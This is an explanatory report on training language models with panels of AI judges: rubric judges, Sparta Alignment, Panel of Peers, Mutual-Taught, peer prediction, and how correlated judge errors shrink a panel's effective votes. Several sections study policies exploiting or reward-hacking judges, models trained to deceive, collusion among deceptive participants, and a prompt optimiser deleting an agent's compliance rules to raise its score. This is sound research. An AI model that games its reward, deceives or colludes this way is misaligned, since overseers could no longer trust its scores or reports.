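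The filter also discards useful disagreement. In similar runs with a newer DeepSeek model, it removed a quarter of the responses. GPT-4o mini had rated 99.6% of these higher than DeepSeek had, so the two judges mostly differed in strictness. One removed response argued that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow could be overridden, which the rubric explicitly ruled out. GPT-4o mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek 1.96. DeepSeek was right by the rubric, but the filter kept its low rating from being used to train the policy. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter could also discard a correct low rating when only one judge notices a safety problem.

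### Teaching the panel's verdicts to one judge

Running several large models on every response is slow. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a 2026 paper from Huawei, Yu, Wang and colleagues instead collect the large models' grades in advance and train a smaller judge to reproduce them. Several frontier models grade sample responses against a rubric, giving each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the median becomes the training label. Using the median limits how far a single outlier can shift the label. If three models give 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, while the mean would be 0.67.

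The training set contained 18,251 graded examples with 58,224 criteria. For 61% of these criteria, the judge only extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a number, and a program checks it. The judge's agreement with the panel on new examples rose considerably:

| Judge | Criteria handled correctly | Whole examples handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.7% | 51.9% |
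| Supervised fine-tuning | 94.3% | 85.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95.0% | 87.3% |

Part of the gain came from learning the output format. On criteria that need judgment, agreement with the panel rose from 77.0% to 93.1%. These figures measure how well the judge imitates the panel, so a mistake that most of the teachers share counts as a correct answer. The trained judge also gave undeserved credit on 18% of criteria when it graded responses written to fool it.

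Yu and colleagues then used the judge to train Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images. Its average score on 15 benchmarks was 73.5 before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a check of the final answer raised it to between 76.4 and 77.4, depending on the training data, and their full system raised it to between 77.7 and 78.2. The full system also changed the rubrics, the exact checks and the way scores combine, so the extra 0.8 to 1.7 points cannot be attributed to the judge alone. The experiments did not compare median labels with labels from one good teacher, so they do not show how much pooling contributed.

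### What does the extra supervision cost?

Generating the fine-tuning answers for Mixture of Agents Alignment cost $366, compared with $429 using GPT-4o, a saving of about 15% (the paper gives 23%). The larger saving comes from using the trained Gemma student, which costs about a twentieth as much per token as the group of models and reaches 91% of the group's average benchmark score.

For reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues paid $0.99 for GPT-4o mini's ratings in one run and $3.47 for DeepSeek's. Using both judges therefore costs four and a half times as much as using GPT-4o mini alone, even for the same number of training steps. For the same money, GPT-4o mini could rate every response four times. Testing this would show whether the difference came from the second judge or from the additional ratings.

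Developers could also spend the money on one better judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared policies trained against GPT-4o mini and against the more accurate and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models checked each criterion for which a policy had newly earned credit. In the medical runs with GPT-4o mini, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. But a more expensive judge does not always train a better policy. In Liu and colleagues' medical experiment, GPT-4o cost $18.42, four times as much as the pair, and trained a policy that scored 33.5, slightly below the one trained by GPT-4o mini.

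### Alignment or style?

Higher scores from a GPT-4 judge could mean that the student has become more helpful, or that it has learned to write in a style that language models rate highly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns that a policy can earn high Arena-Hard scores by exploiting the judge.

Tests with exact answers suggest that style explains part of the gain in Mixture of Agents Alignment. Llama's Arena-Hard score more than doubled, but its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 66.7% to 53.5%. Its average over four tests of knowledge, coding, science and mathematics fell from 52.7% to 51.4%, while Gemma's rose from 54.1% to 54.9%. Neither student became much more capable, although answers can become clearer or more complete without a change in ability. Human comparisons would help determine how much of the gain comes from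 style, but Wang and colleagues report none for their students.

The panel was better than its members at recognising the safer of two responses, but none of the benchmarks used on the students tested whether they refuse harmful requests. Varied examples may be a drawback in safety training. *More is Less* (2025) found that preference pairs written by several models worked well for general tasks but poorly for safety training with DPO, where models learned better from their own outputs. Mixture of Agents Alignment does use the student's own responses for DPO, and a variant that used responses written by the group did worse on the general benchmarks.

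HealthBench labels some conversations as clear emergencies. In the medical experiment, every policy that Liu and colleagues broke down by category scored lower on these conversations than the untrained model, whether it was trained by one judge or two. The untrained model scored 38.1, the policy trained by DeepSeek alone scored 37.0, and the policy trained by the best pair of judges scored 34.7.

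## Can a group of language models align one another without human labels?

Groups of language models have improved for a few rounds by answering prompts, judging one another's answers and training on the verdicts. Every member of the group changes, unlike in a fixed panel that supervises a separate student model. In the best-known experiment, the largest gains came on open-ended tasks graded by another language model. People still trained the starting models, chose the prompts and, in that experiment, supplied the labelled questions used to choose which model to report.

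### One duel in Sparta Alignment

Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Sparta Alignment*, wanted to avoid the self-preference and lack of variety that limit a model trained on its own judgments. In their method, every model competes, judges and learns:

1. The system picks a prompt and a first model at random. With a probability of 60% it also draws the opponent at random, and otherwise it chooses one of the five models closest in reputation.
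2. Both models answer the prompt.
3. All the other models score both answers out of ten.
4. The answer with the higher weighted score becomes the preferred one in a preference pair.
5. The winner gains reputation and the loser gives some up.
6. At the end of the round, every model trains with DPO on all the pairs.

The weighted score of an answer is

s̄ = ( R₁s₁ + R₂s₂ + … + Rₖsₖ ) / ( R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ )

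where sₖ is the score from judge k and Rₖ is that judge's reputation. Here is an invented duel with three judges:

| Judge's reputation | Score for answer A | Score for answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 5 |
| 100 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 | 2 | 7 |
| Weighted score | **6.0** | 5.4 |
| Plain mean | 5.33 | **5.67** |

B would win if every vote counted equally, but the third judge's vote counts for less because of its low reputation, so A wins the duel. All five models in the pool, the two competitors and the three judges, would then train to write more like A.

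All models start with the same reputation. After the duel, A's reputation changes by

κ · ( s̄(A) − s̄(B) ) · tanh(σ) · max( |Φ(z) − Φ(−z)|, ε )

The constant κ sets the scale, and the score gap is positive if A won and negative if it lost. σ measures how much A's reputation has fluctuated recently. Because tanh(σ) is close to 0 for a steady reputation and close to 1 for an unstable one, a steady reputation changes slowly. In the last factor, z is the gap between the two models' reputations divided by their combined fluctuation, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ε is a small minimum.

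The last factor has the same value whichever model wins, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as extra credit for beating a stronger opponent. Suppose κ is 1, σ is 1 for both models, and A wins by two points. If the reputations differ by 2, A gains about 1.28, whether it had the higher or the lower reputation. If they differ by 0.2, A gains about 0.17. A leading model in Sparta can therefore build its reputation by beating weak ones, whereas a chess rating rises much more after an upset than after an expected win.

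Models earn reputation by writing answers that win, not by judging well, and a model can be good at one without being good at the other. If long answers tend to win, the votes of models that write them count for more in later duels, and those models may well prefer long answers as judges too. Another rule reduces the vote of one more low-ranked judge each round, and the reduction stays even if the judge's reputation recovers. The first judge loses its whole vote, the second keeps 10%, the third keeps 20%, and so on.

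### Where the gains appeared

The main experiment used ten versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on a different kind of data, such as code, scientific text or conversation. Training ran for eight rounds of 1,000 prompts. Jiang and colleagues compared Sparta with four methods in which one model aligns itself: Self-Rewarding, Meta-Rewarding, SPIN and SPPO. Unlike Sparta, SPIN trains on reference answers and SPPO uses a separate reward model.

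Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the first two datasets in the table out of ten. The other figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Dataset | Best starting model | Best of the four baselines | Sparta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (following instructions) | 5.36 | 5.56 | **7.12** |
| COM² (common sense) | 5.27 | 5.74 | **6.35** |
| MedQA (medicine) | 59.9 | 62.3 | **66.2** |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.8 | 78.5 | **81.3** |
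| MATH, easy | 51.6 | 51.6 | **53.0** |
| MATH, medium | 38.9 | 38.5 | **39.6** |
| MATH, hard | 19.9 | 21.0 | **21.2** |
| Normad, values | 68.1 | 69.6 | **71.5** |
| Normad, rules of thumb | 70.0 | **70.7** | **70.7** |
| Normad, countries | 68.8 | **69.9** | 68.8 |
| Knowledge Crosswords | 55.0 | **58.0** | 56.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 41.0 | 42.1 | **42.4** |

Sparta beat the best baseline on nine datasets and tied on one. Its lead was statistically significant on five: Alpaca, COM², MedQA, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. On hard MATH problems, it answered two or three more questions correctly out of 1,269. The paper's main result is an average improvement of 7% over the strongest baseline, but the 28% improvement on Alpaca raises that average considerably.

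Some of the Alpaca gain may come from learning to answer a prompt instead of continuing it, which is a real improvement but has little to do with values. The researchers tested models on Alpaca, COM², MATH, GSM8K and MedQA without the chat formatting that these models normally expect. In one example from before the training, a model was asked about the smallest breed of dog and began by adding more questions. In another, it was given a medical question with options A–E and added options F–J instead of choosing one. After the training, the model answered both questions directly.

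The judges also favoured detail. Jiang and colleagues report that when two MedQA responses gave the same final answer, the shorter one consistently lost. One example question asks which condition poses the greatest risk to a five-day-old baby fed only breast milk, without supplements. Both responses chose anaemia from lack of iron, and the judges preferred the longer one. The researchers present this as a case of choosing the more accurate response, and all ten models were trained to favour the longer explanation. But both responses are wrong. The right answer is rickets, because breast milk contains little vitamin D, while a full-term baby's iron stores last for months.

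The researchers still used human labels to choose which model to report. Ten models and eight rounds produce 80 checkpoints, and for each dataset the researchers picked the one that scored best on a validation set, then tested it on separate questions. This selection doesn't inflate the test score, but it means only the training was label-free. A developer without labelled questions would have to choose a model by its reputation instead, and reputation had an average correlation of only 0.21 with performance.

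### Larger and more varied groups

A pool of ten models scored 19.1% higher than a pool of three on Alpaca, 33.1% higher on COM² and 6.1% higher on MedQA. Each duel has eight judges in the larger pool but only one in the smaller, so the comparison reflects both the change from one judge to a panel and the greater variety of answers. A larger pool also produces more checkpoints to choose from.

Variety had a clearer effect. Jiang and colleagues compared a pool of ten different models with a pool of ten copies of the best starting model. The varied pool scored 18.5% higher on average across the same three datasets. Training reduces this variety, though, because every model learns from the same pairs. The average difference in meaning between the models' answers to a prompt fell by about a fifth from the first round to the last, and the researchers concluded that the improvement may not continue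 indefinitely.

Fixing every reputation at its starting value lowered the Alpaca score from 7.12 to 6.17 and GSM8K accuracy from 81.3% to 76.5%, which is below the best starting model. This large effect is odd because reputations tracked performance so weakly. Reputations also determine which models compete against each other, so the benefit may not have come from better judging.

All ten models shared one base, so it was unclear how the method would work with models from different developers. Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, tested a successor on three mixed pools. One pool combined five Qwen variants with Llama, Aya, Pangea and an agent-planning model. The successor keeps the weighted judging but chooses its prompts adaptively, with a bandit algorithm that raises the chance of drawing prompts that have recently been useful.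 Part of a prompt's value depends on the average score s of the answers:

difficulty reward = (10 − s) / (10 − τ) if s is at least τ, and 0 otherwise

If τ were 4, a score of 5 would give 0.83 and a score of 9 would give 0.17. The rest of the value depends on the difference between the two answers' scores. This method had the highest average over 12 benchmarks in all three pools, beating the best rival training method by up to 7.4%.

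Prompt selection relies on the same judges as the duels. If all the models share the same factual error, they will give a wrong answer high marks. The algorithm will then treat the prompt as mastered and draw it less often, so the group will train least on the errors its judges fail to detect.

### Peers that answer questions about images

*Improving Large Vision and Language Models* (Hernandez, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler design called Panel of Peers. Three vision-language models, built on Mistral, Vicuna and Llama 3, each wrote 15 answers to a question about an image. All three scored every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, coherence and complexity, and the method averaged these scores without weighting them by reputation. The best and worst answers became a preference pair if the best scored at least 85% of the maximum. The models then trained on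 these pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, for three rounds of about 300,000 pairs each.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral version | 47.7 | 54.3 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| Vicuna version | 48.0 | 53.1 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 version | 48.7 | 55.6 | 57.3 | 58.2 |

The figures are average scores on 15 benchmarks, most of which have reference answers. They are stronger evidence that the answers improved than Sparta's Alpaca score is, because a pleasing style can't do much to raise the score on a multiple-choice question. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and scores levelled off after the third. The training questions overlapped with the training sets of four benchmarks, though the answers weren't included. On those four, the Vicuna version gained about 16 points on average, compared with about 7 on the other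 eleven.

Hernandez and colleagues also fine-tuned the Vicuna version on the dataset's own answers to the 900,000 questions, and it scored 54.0, about three points less than with peer feedback. The researchers point out that the dataset's answers are short and sometimes wrong. Plain fine-tuning also has no rejected answers to learn from, so the gap doesn't show that peer feedback is more accurate than the answer key.

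The results barely changed when models could no longer score their own answers, so removing self-preference can't explain much of the panel's benefit in this setting. The models could learn from their peers' judgments, but they scored higher when larger, stronger models from outside the panel did the grading.

### A policy and a reward model that train each other

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked with a pair of models instead of a pool. They wanted to keep the reward model up to date as the policy changed, without collecting new human labels.

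They alternated two steps. In the first, the reward model ranked the policy's responses, and they trained the policy on the rankings with DPO. In the second, the old and updated policies answered the same prompts. They assumed the updated policy's response was better and trained the reward model on these pairs, mixed with some of its own earlier rankings. They discarded a pair if the old reward model scored the newer response more than one standard deviation lower than the older one.

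With Llama 3 8B as the policy, the method did better than three rounds of DPO against a fixed reward model:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.1 | 20.6 | **75.2** | **65.7** |
| DPO, fixed reward model | 47.2 | 34.7 | 69.7 | 65.2 |
| Mutual-Taught | **54.1** | **38.4** | 70.7 | 64.1 |

The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning, while safety stayed at 87.8%. The improvement also carried over to another policy, a Mistral model, which scored 46.8% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with the updated reward model and 42.0% when trained with the original.

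The weak point is the assumption that newer responses are better. If the policy has found a way to exploit the reward model, its newer responses contain more of the exploit, and the second step trains the reward model to prefer it. The filter offers little protection, because the old reward model scores exploits highly. The researchers also used the reward model to decide when to stop, ending training if fewer than 60% of the new policy's responses beat the old policy's. In a longer run, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.7% to 44.9% over three rounds, then dropped to 40.3% in the fourth, where the win rate according to the reward model was 57.7%. The rule would have stopped training in time, but a win rate above 50% means the reward model still rated the worse policy as an improvement.

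Unlike Sparta, Mutual-Taught relies on labels, because its reward model had learned from preference data before the experiment began. The loop makes further use of that supervision but doesn't replace it.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction scores an answer without asking any model whether it is good. Economists developed the idea for surveys and crowdsourcing, where nobody can check the answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it for training language models. Several models, the participants, answer a question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, both before and after reading a different participant's answer:

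score of answer A = log P( B | A ) − log P( B )

Here B is the other participant's answer, and the probabilities come from the expert. Suppose the expert initially gives B a probability of 2%. If reading A raises this to 8%, A scores log 4 (about +1.39). If A is misleading and lowers the probability to 1%, it scores −0.69. Every participant's answer is used in each role, and the scores are added together. To train a model, the researchers turn the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question into a preference pair for DPO.

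An informed answer should score better than a vague or false one because it is more useful for predicting what others will write, including their likely mistakes. The expert doesn't have to be able to answer correctly itself.

The claim that the method resists deception rests on a theorem from game theory. If every participant reports its honest belief and the expert reports honest probabilities, no model can raise its expected score by lying alone. No other stable arrangement gives any model a higher expected score. The theorem assumes that all the models share a prior, meaning they agree on how likely each combination of answers is.

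Real models don't agree on that, so Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem for models with different priors. Honesty is then nearly optimal, to within ε, if the models' priors are a random sample from one population and the numbers of participants and experts are each at least

(16 · V / ε) · log( V/ε + N/δ )

V bounds the sum of how strongly answers can be related within one prior and how much the priors can differ, N is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With V = 2, ε = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and four multiple-choice options, the formula gives 284 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to about a thousand characters, it gives more than 300,000. Far fewer may be enough in practice because this is a worst-case bound, but it provides no guarantee for a group of four.

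The training experiment used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and an expert with 135 million parameters, on questions covering 85 subjects. Qiu and colleagues first damaged a Llama model by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it on 120,000 pairs chosen by peer prediction. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a model with 7 billion parameters as an ordinary judge. The same training had little effect on an undamaged Llama model, so the result shows only that peer prediction can repair a model that has learned to deceive.

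A tiny expert worked well for a reason. It can't solve the question, so its predictions depend heavily on the answer it has just read. Larger experts did worse at spotting correct answers, while ordinary judges improved with size. These are the correlations between an answer's score and whether it was correct:

| Parameters | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
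| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

A developer who has a competent and trustworthy judge should probably use it. Peer prediction is more attractive when the participants are far stronger than any trusted judge, because in separate tests ordinary judges did worse than chance on deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

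The theorems cover only a single participant lying alone. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. A much smaller expert gave better results with two deceptive participants and mixed results with three. Qiu and colleagues list collusion as an unsolved problem. Models could collude without planning to, since similar training could lead them to the same convenient falsehood.

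The theorems also use "honest" narrowly, to mean that a participant reports what it believes, so a false belief that everyone shares can earn a high score. The method tracked accuracy well in mathematics, with a correlation of 0.80 across subjects, but the correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Questions about values often have no answer key, so it would be hard to tell whether the scores on them were right.

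A related method uses the same measure in nearly the opposite way. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer mathematics questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and treated the last answer as the group's. Each model then trains on its own answer, which gets more weight the less it helped predict the final one. If r is the peer prediction score, the weight is σ(−r/3), so an answer with r = −3 gets a weight of 0.73 and one with r = +3 gets 0.27. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three benchmarks. The researchers describe the larger updates as corrections, but the loss makes each model's own answer more likely even when it disagrees with the group, so it is hard to say why the method worked.

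### What ties a closed group to human values?

Agreement alone does not align language models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a Qwen model earned a reward whenever its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. It learned to answer "0" to every science question, even when its reasoning had reached the right answer, and collected the full reward. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), this kind of training can improve a model at first and then collapse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes when label-free training works as an open question.

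Bringing in other models helps somewhat. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on its own solutions whose answers matched the consensus of other models. Its accuracy on three benchmarks changed by +4.5, −1.3 and −0.7 points, compared with +1.5, −2.3 and −0.7 when it trained on solutions that matched its own majority answer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training on the consensus of others gave about 81% of the gain from training on true answers on one mathematics benchmark. These figures come from single training runs, and mathematics is a favourable case because wrong answers tend to differ from one another while right ones match, which isn't true of opinions about politeness or fairness.

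Most of the human influence on a closed group comes before training starts. People wrote much of the text that the models learned from, chose the prompts and wrote the instructions for judging. Neither Sparta's reputation updates nor Panel of Peers' averages check whether the group still follows those instructions as people meant them. A mistake can also grow once a model optimises against it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated system that rewrote an agent's prompt to agree better with a judge. One label was reversed, so the system deleted the agent's rules on tax compliance, and the score went up. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which political bias grew over repeated rounds of self-training. Jiang and colleagues warn that Sparta could spread a bias in the same way if a biased model gained a high reputation.

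Their experiment didn't test for this. Its safety measure was TruthfulQA, where the score rose by 1.4 points, but it did not test whether the models refuse harmful requests. Its closest measure of human values was Normad, a benchmark of cultural norms with three test sets of 132 questions each. Accuracy rose by the equivalent of four or five questions on the values set and one on rules of thumb, and did not change on countries. Panel of Peers measured skill with images, and Mutual-Taught measured chat quality with GPT-4 as the judge. None of the three projects had people compare the models before and after training, and none ran for more than eight rounds, so slow drift away from what people want could have gone unnoticed.

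## How many independent opinions does a panel of language models give?

On the tasks where researchers have measured this, panels of 9 to 32 language models mostly gave about as much information as two or three independent judges would. The models tend to be wrong on the same items, and adding similar models doesn't change that. A panel can still beat each of its members, but training a policy against it makes the shared mistakes more harmful.

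### The jury argument

The case for panels goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each judge picks the better of two responses 70% of the time. If the judges' mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%, and accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. (The theorem also works in reverse. Judges that are right less than half the time do worse when they vote.)

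If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 70% of the time. Real panels fall between this case and full independence.

To place a panel on that range, let each judge's error have variance σ², and let φ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The average of k errors then has the variance

( k·σ² + k(k − 1)·φσ² ) / k² = σ² · ( 1 + (k − 1)φ ) / k

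The first term in the bracket on the left comes from each judge's own error, and the second from every pair of judges erring together. For independent judges φ is zero, which leaves σ²/k. The effective number of votes, kₑ, is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance as the panel's:

kₑ = k / ( 1 + (k − 1)φ )

The statistician Leslie Kish used the same correction for survey samples in 1965. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to a panel of nine language models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. That gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. With the same correlation, other panel sizes give:

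| Judges | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 1 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.56 |

However many similar judges a panel has, it is worth at most 1/φ independent votes, or about 2.6. The correlation φ must be measured between the judges' errors rather than their scores, because two perfect judges would give identical scores without making any errors.

### A test with nine judges

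Kohli used nine judges from seven model families, with two models each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The judges answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more likely of two explanations. Kohli treated the majority human label as correct. The 1,000 pairs of responses Kohli also used came from RewardBench.

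To estimate what independent judges would have achieved, Kohli simulated votes with each judge's own error rates at three levels of difficulty.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Expected if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

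The panel roughly matched its best member on MNLI and trailed it everywhere else. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges made the panel more accurate. Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the sampling temperature left the effective number of independent opinions between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would almost never all agree on a wrong label. Developers who train only on unanimous labels will therefore keep these errors.

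Some of these errors are debatable, since people also disagreed about the labels. All nine judges missed the majority label on 51 MNLI items, but 36 of those were from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, though, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

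For comparison, Kohli estimated that panels of ten people have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the 100 available, rather than following ten actual annotators through the dataset. The simulated people are therefore independent by construction, and their errors correlate only because some items are harder than others. Real annotators with lasting habits might have fewer effective votes. The estimate also shows that roughly four to six effective votes is a fairer target for the models than nine, which was unrealistic. They reached about half of that fairer target.

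More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. Dawid–Skene, a 1979 method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, gave the best stable result. It raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about 11% of the gap to independent voting, but lowered accuracy on MNLI. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

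Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can make up for correlated votes. The results don't quite support that, because putting all the weight on the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI. In practice, though, developers need correct answers to find out which judge is best.

### More judges, or the same judge again

A panel much larger than nine judges can still give only about two effective votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on the same three datasets, and the formula gave 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes.

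Another measure is the number of randomly chosen people who would reproduce the spread of all 100 human labels as closely as the panel's votes do, so it doesn't treat the majority label as the only right answer. By this measure, the panel was equivalent to 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Unlimited similar judges would raise these figures only to an estimated 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. On a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 judges was equivalent to 1.5 people.

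Asking one model several times adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) examined juries formed by sampling the same judge repeatedly on LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading pairs of responses. When every vote came from the same Qwen3 model, the errors had a correlation of 0.944 to 0.972, so five votes were worth less than 1.05 independent votes. For MiniMax models the correlation was 0.664 to 0.706, and five votes were worth about 1.3 or 1.4. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% with three votes and 48.2% with five. Having a cheap judge rate every response four times may therefore add very little. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than independent votes would have, so adding a second judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first judge's.

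### Panels that beat their members

The best-known evidence in favour of panels comes from an older paper, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which compared GPT-4 with PoLL, a panel of three small models. The first three columns below show how often each judge agreed with human annotators, after a correction for chance, on whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of chat models correlated with the ranking by human voters on Chatbot Arena.

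| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Arena ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.817 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | **0.873** | 0.883 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.883 |
| Panel of the last three | **0.763** | **0.906** | 0.867 | **0.917** |

The panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4. Verga and colleagues list each member's results, and the panel beat its best member in three of the four columns, so Kohli plays down the conflict by describing PoLL as a comparison with the average judge. The margins over the best member were small, however, and GPT-4 was a weak baseline on Natural Questions, where its agreement rose from 0.627 to 0.725 when it was prompted not to overthink.

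A panel can be useful even if its effective number of votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every member. A panel is less likely to beat its best judge when that judge is far ahead of the others. On SNLI the best judge was 6.5 points more accurate than the panel, so adding the other eight votes lowered accuracy. PoLL's members were closer in ability, and they were given the reference answer on the factual questions.

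### Estimating the shared bias

A plain vote ignores the possibility that several judges like a response for the same bad reason. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to estimate such shared biases from the judges' scores alone, without correct answers. Their method treats each score as a mixture of true quality, a few hidden influences that affect many judges, and noise. It uses the way the judges' scores vary together to separate links between particular judges from patterns across the whole panel. The version for numerical scores assumes that the strongest panel-wide pattern is quality and the others are bias, and weights the judges accordingly.

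With 11 to 20 small models as judges, this version had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical ratings. The largest reduction was on UltraFeedback, where its error was 26.8% lower than that of a majority vote and about 9% lower than that of a simple average. On five of six datasets with yes-or-no labels or preferences, one of the two versions of CARE was the most accurate method, but it was not always the same version. On one preference dataset, the version for numerical scores was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for a majority vote.

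CARE also marked some empty answers correct less often than a majority vote of the judges did. When the entire response was "Thought process:", the majority vote marked it correct 67.4% of the time, and CARE never did. When the response contained only a promise to think step by step, the majority vote marked it correct 57.1% of the time and CARE 39.2%.

The weak point is the assumption that the strongest pattern the judges share is quality. Afrin and Shihab's proof about shared errors shows that some assumption is unavoidable, and this one may be reasonable for varied, ordinary responses. But after a policy has learned that every judge scores long answers higher, the strongest pattern could be length. When the assumption is in doubt, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right pattern.

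### What optimisation adds

So far the responses have been fixed, but training searches for responses that the panel overrates. As with reward-model ensembles, averaging removes only the errors that the judges don't share. Afrin and Shihab's formulas show how this affects disagreement. Let c be the error that all judges share on a response and u a judge's private error, all independent of one another. For k judges,

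variance of the panel's average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / k

average disagreement = Var(u) · (k − 1) / k

Disagreement means the variance of the judges' scores around their own average, and it depends only on the private errors. Reputation weights like those in Sparta don't remove c either, since the weights add up to one. Two invented panels of four judges show how misleading disagreement can be:

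| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Variance of average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| Panel B | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 0.60 |

Panel A's judges hardly ever disagree, and its average is much less reliable.

The earlier bound on the quality lost in best-of-n sampling can be rewritten with the effective number of votes. As long as extreme errors are rare, half of that bound limits how much the panel can be expected to overrate the winner of N responses:

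σ · √( 2 · log N / kₑ )

where σ is the typical size of one judge's error. (This leaves out any error that is the same for every response to the prompt, because it can't affect which one wins.) The ceiling falls with the effective number of votes, not the number of judges. With σ = 1 and, purely for illustration, the correlation from Kohli's MNLI panel, the ceilings are:

| | 16 responses | 256 responses |
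|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.35 | 3.33 |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.391 | 1.59 | 2.26 |
| Nine independent judges | 0.78 | 1.11 |

Widening the search from 16 to 256 responses cancels most of the improvement from adding eight judges. These figures are upper limits, so the actual values may be lower. They apply to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors remain as well behaved throughout, which is hard to guarantee when training a policy against the panel.

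### Audits on real models

Afrin and Shihab tested this with small generators and reward models. In the first audit, four reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. With 32 responses per prompt, using four reward models instead of one reduced the overrating of the winning response from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality lost by not picking the best response fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first generator and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second. They tried only one panel of four, so its particular members may explain part of the change, and they used another reward model as the gold standard.

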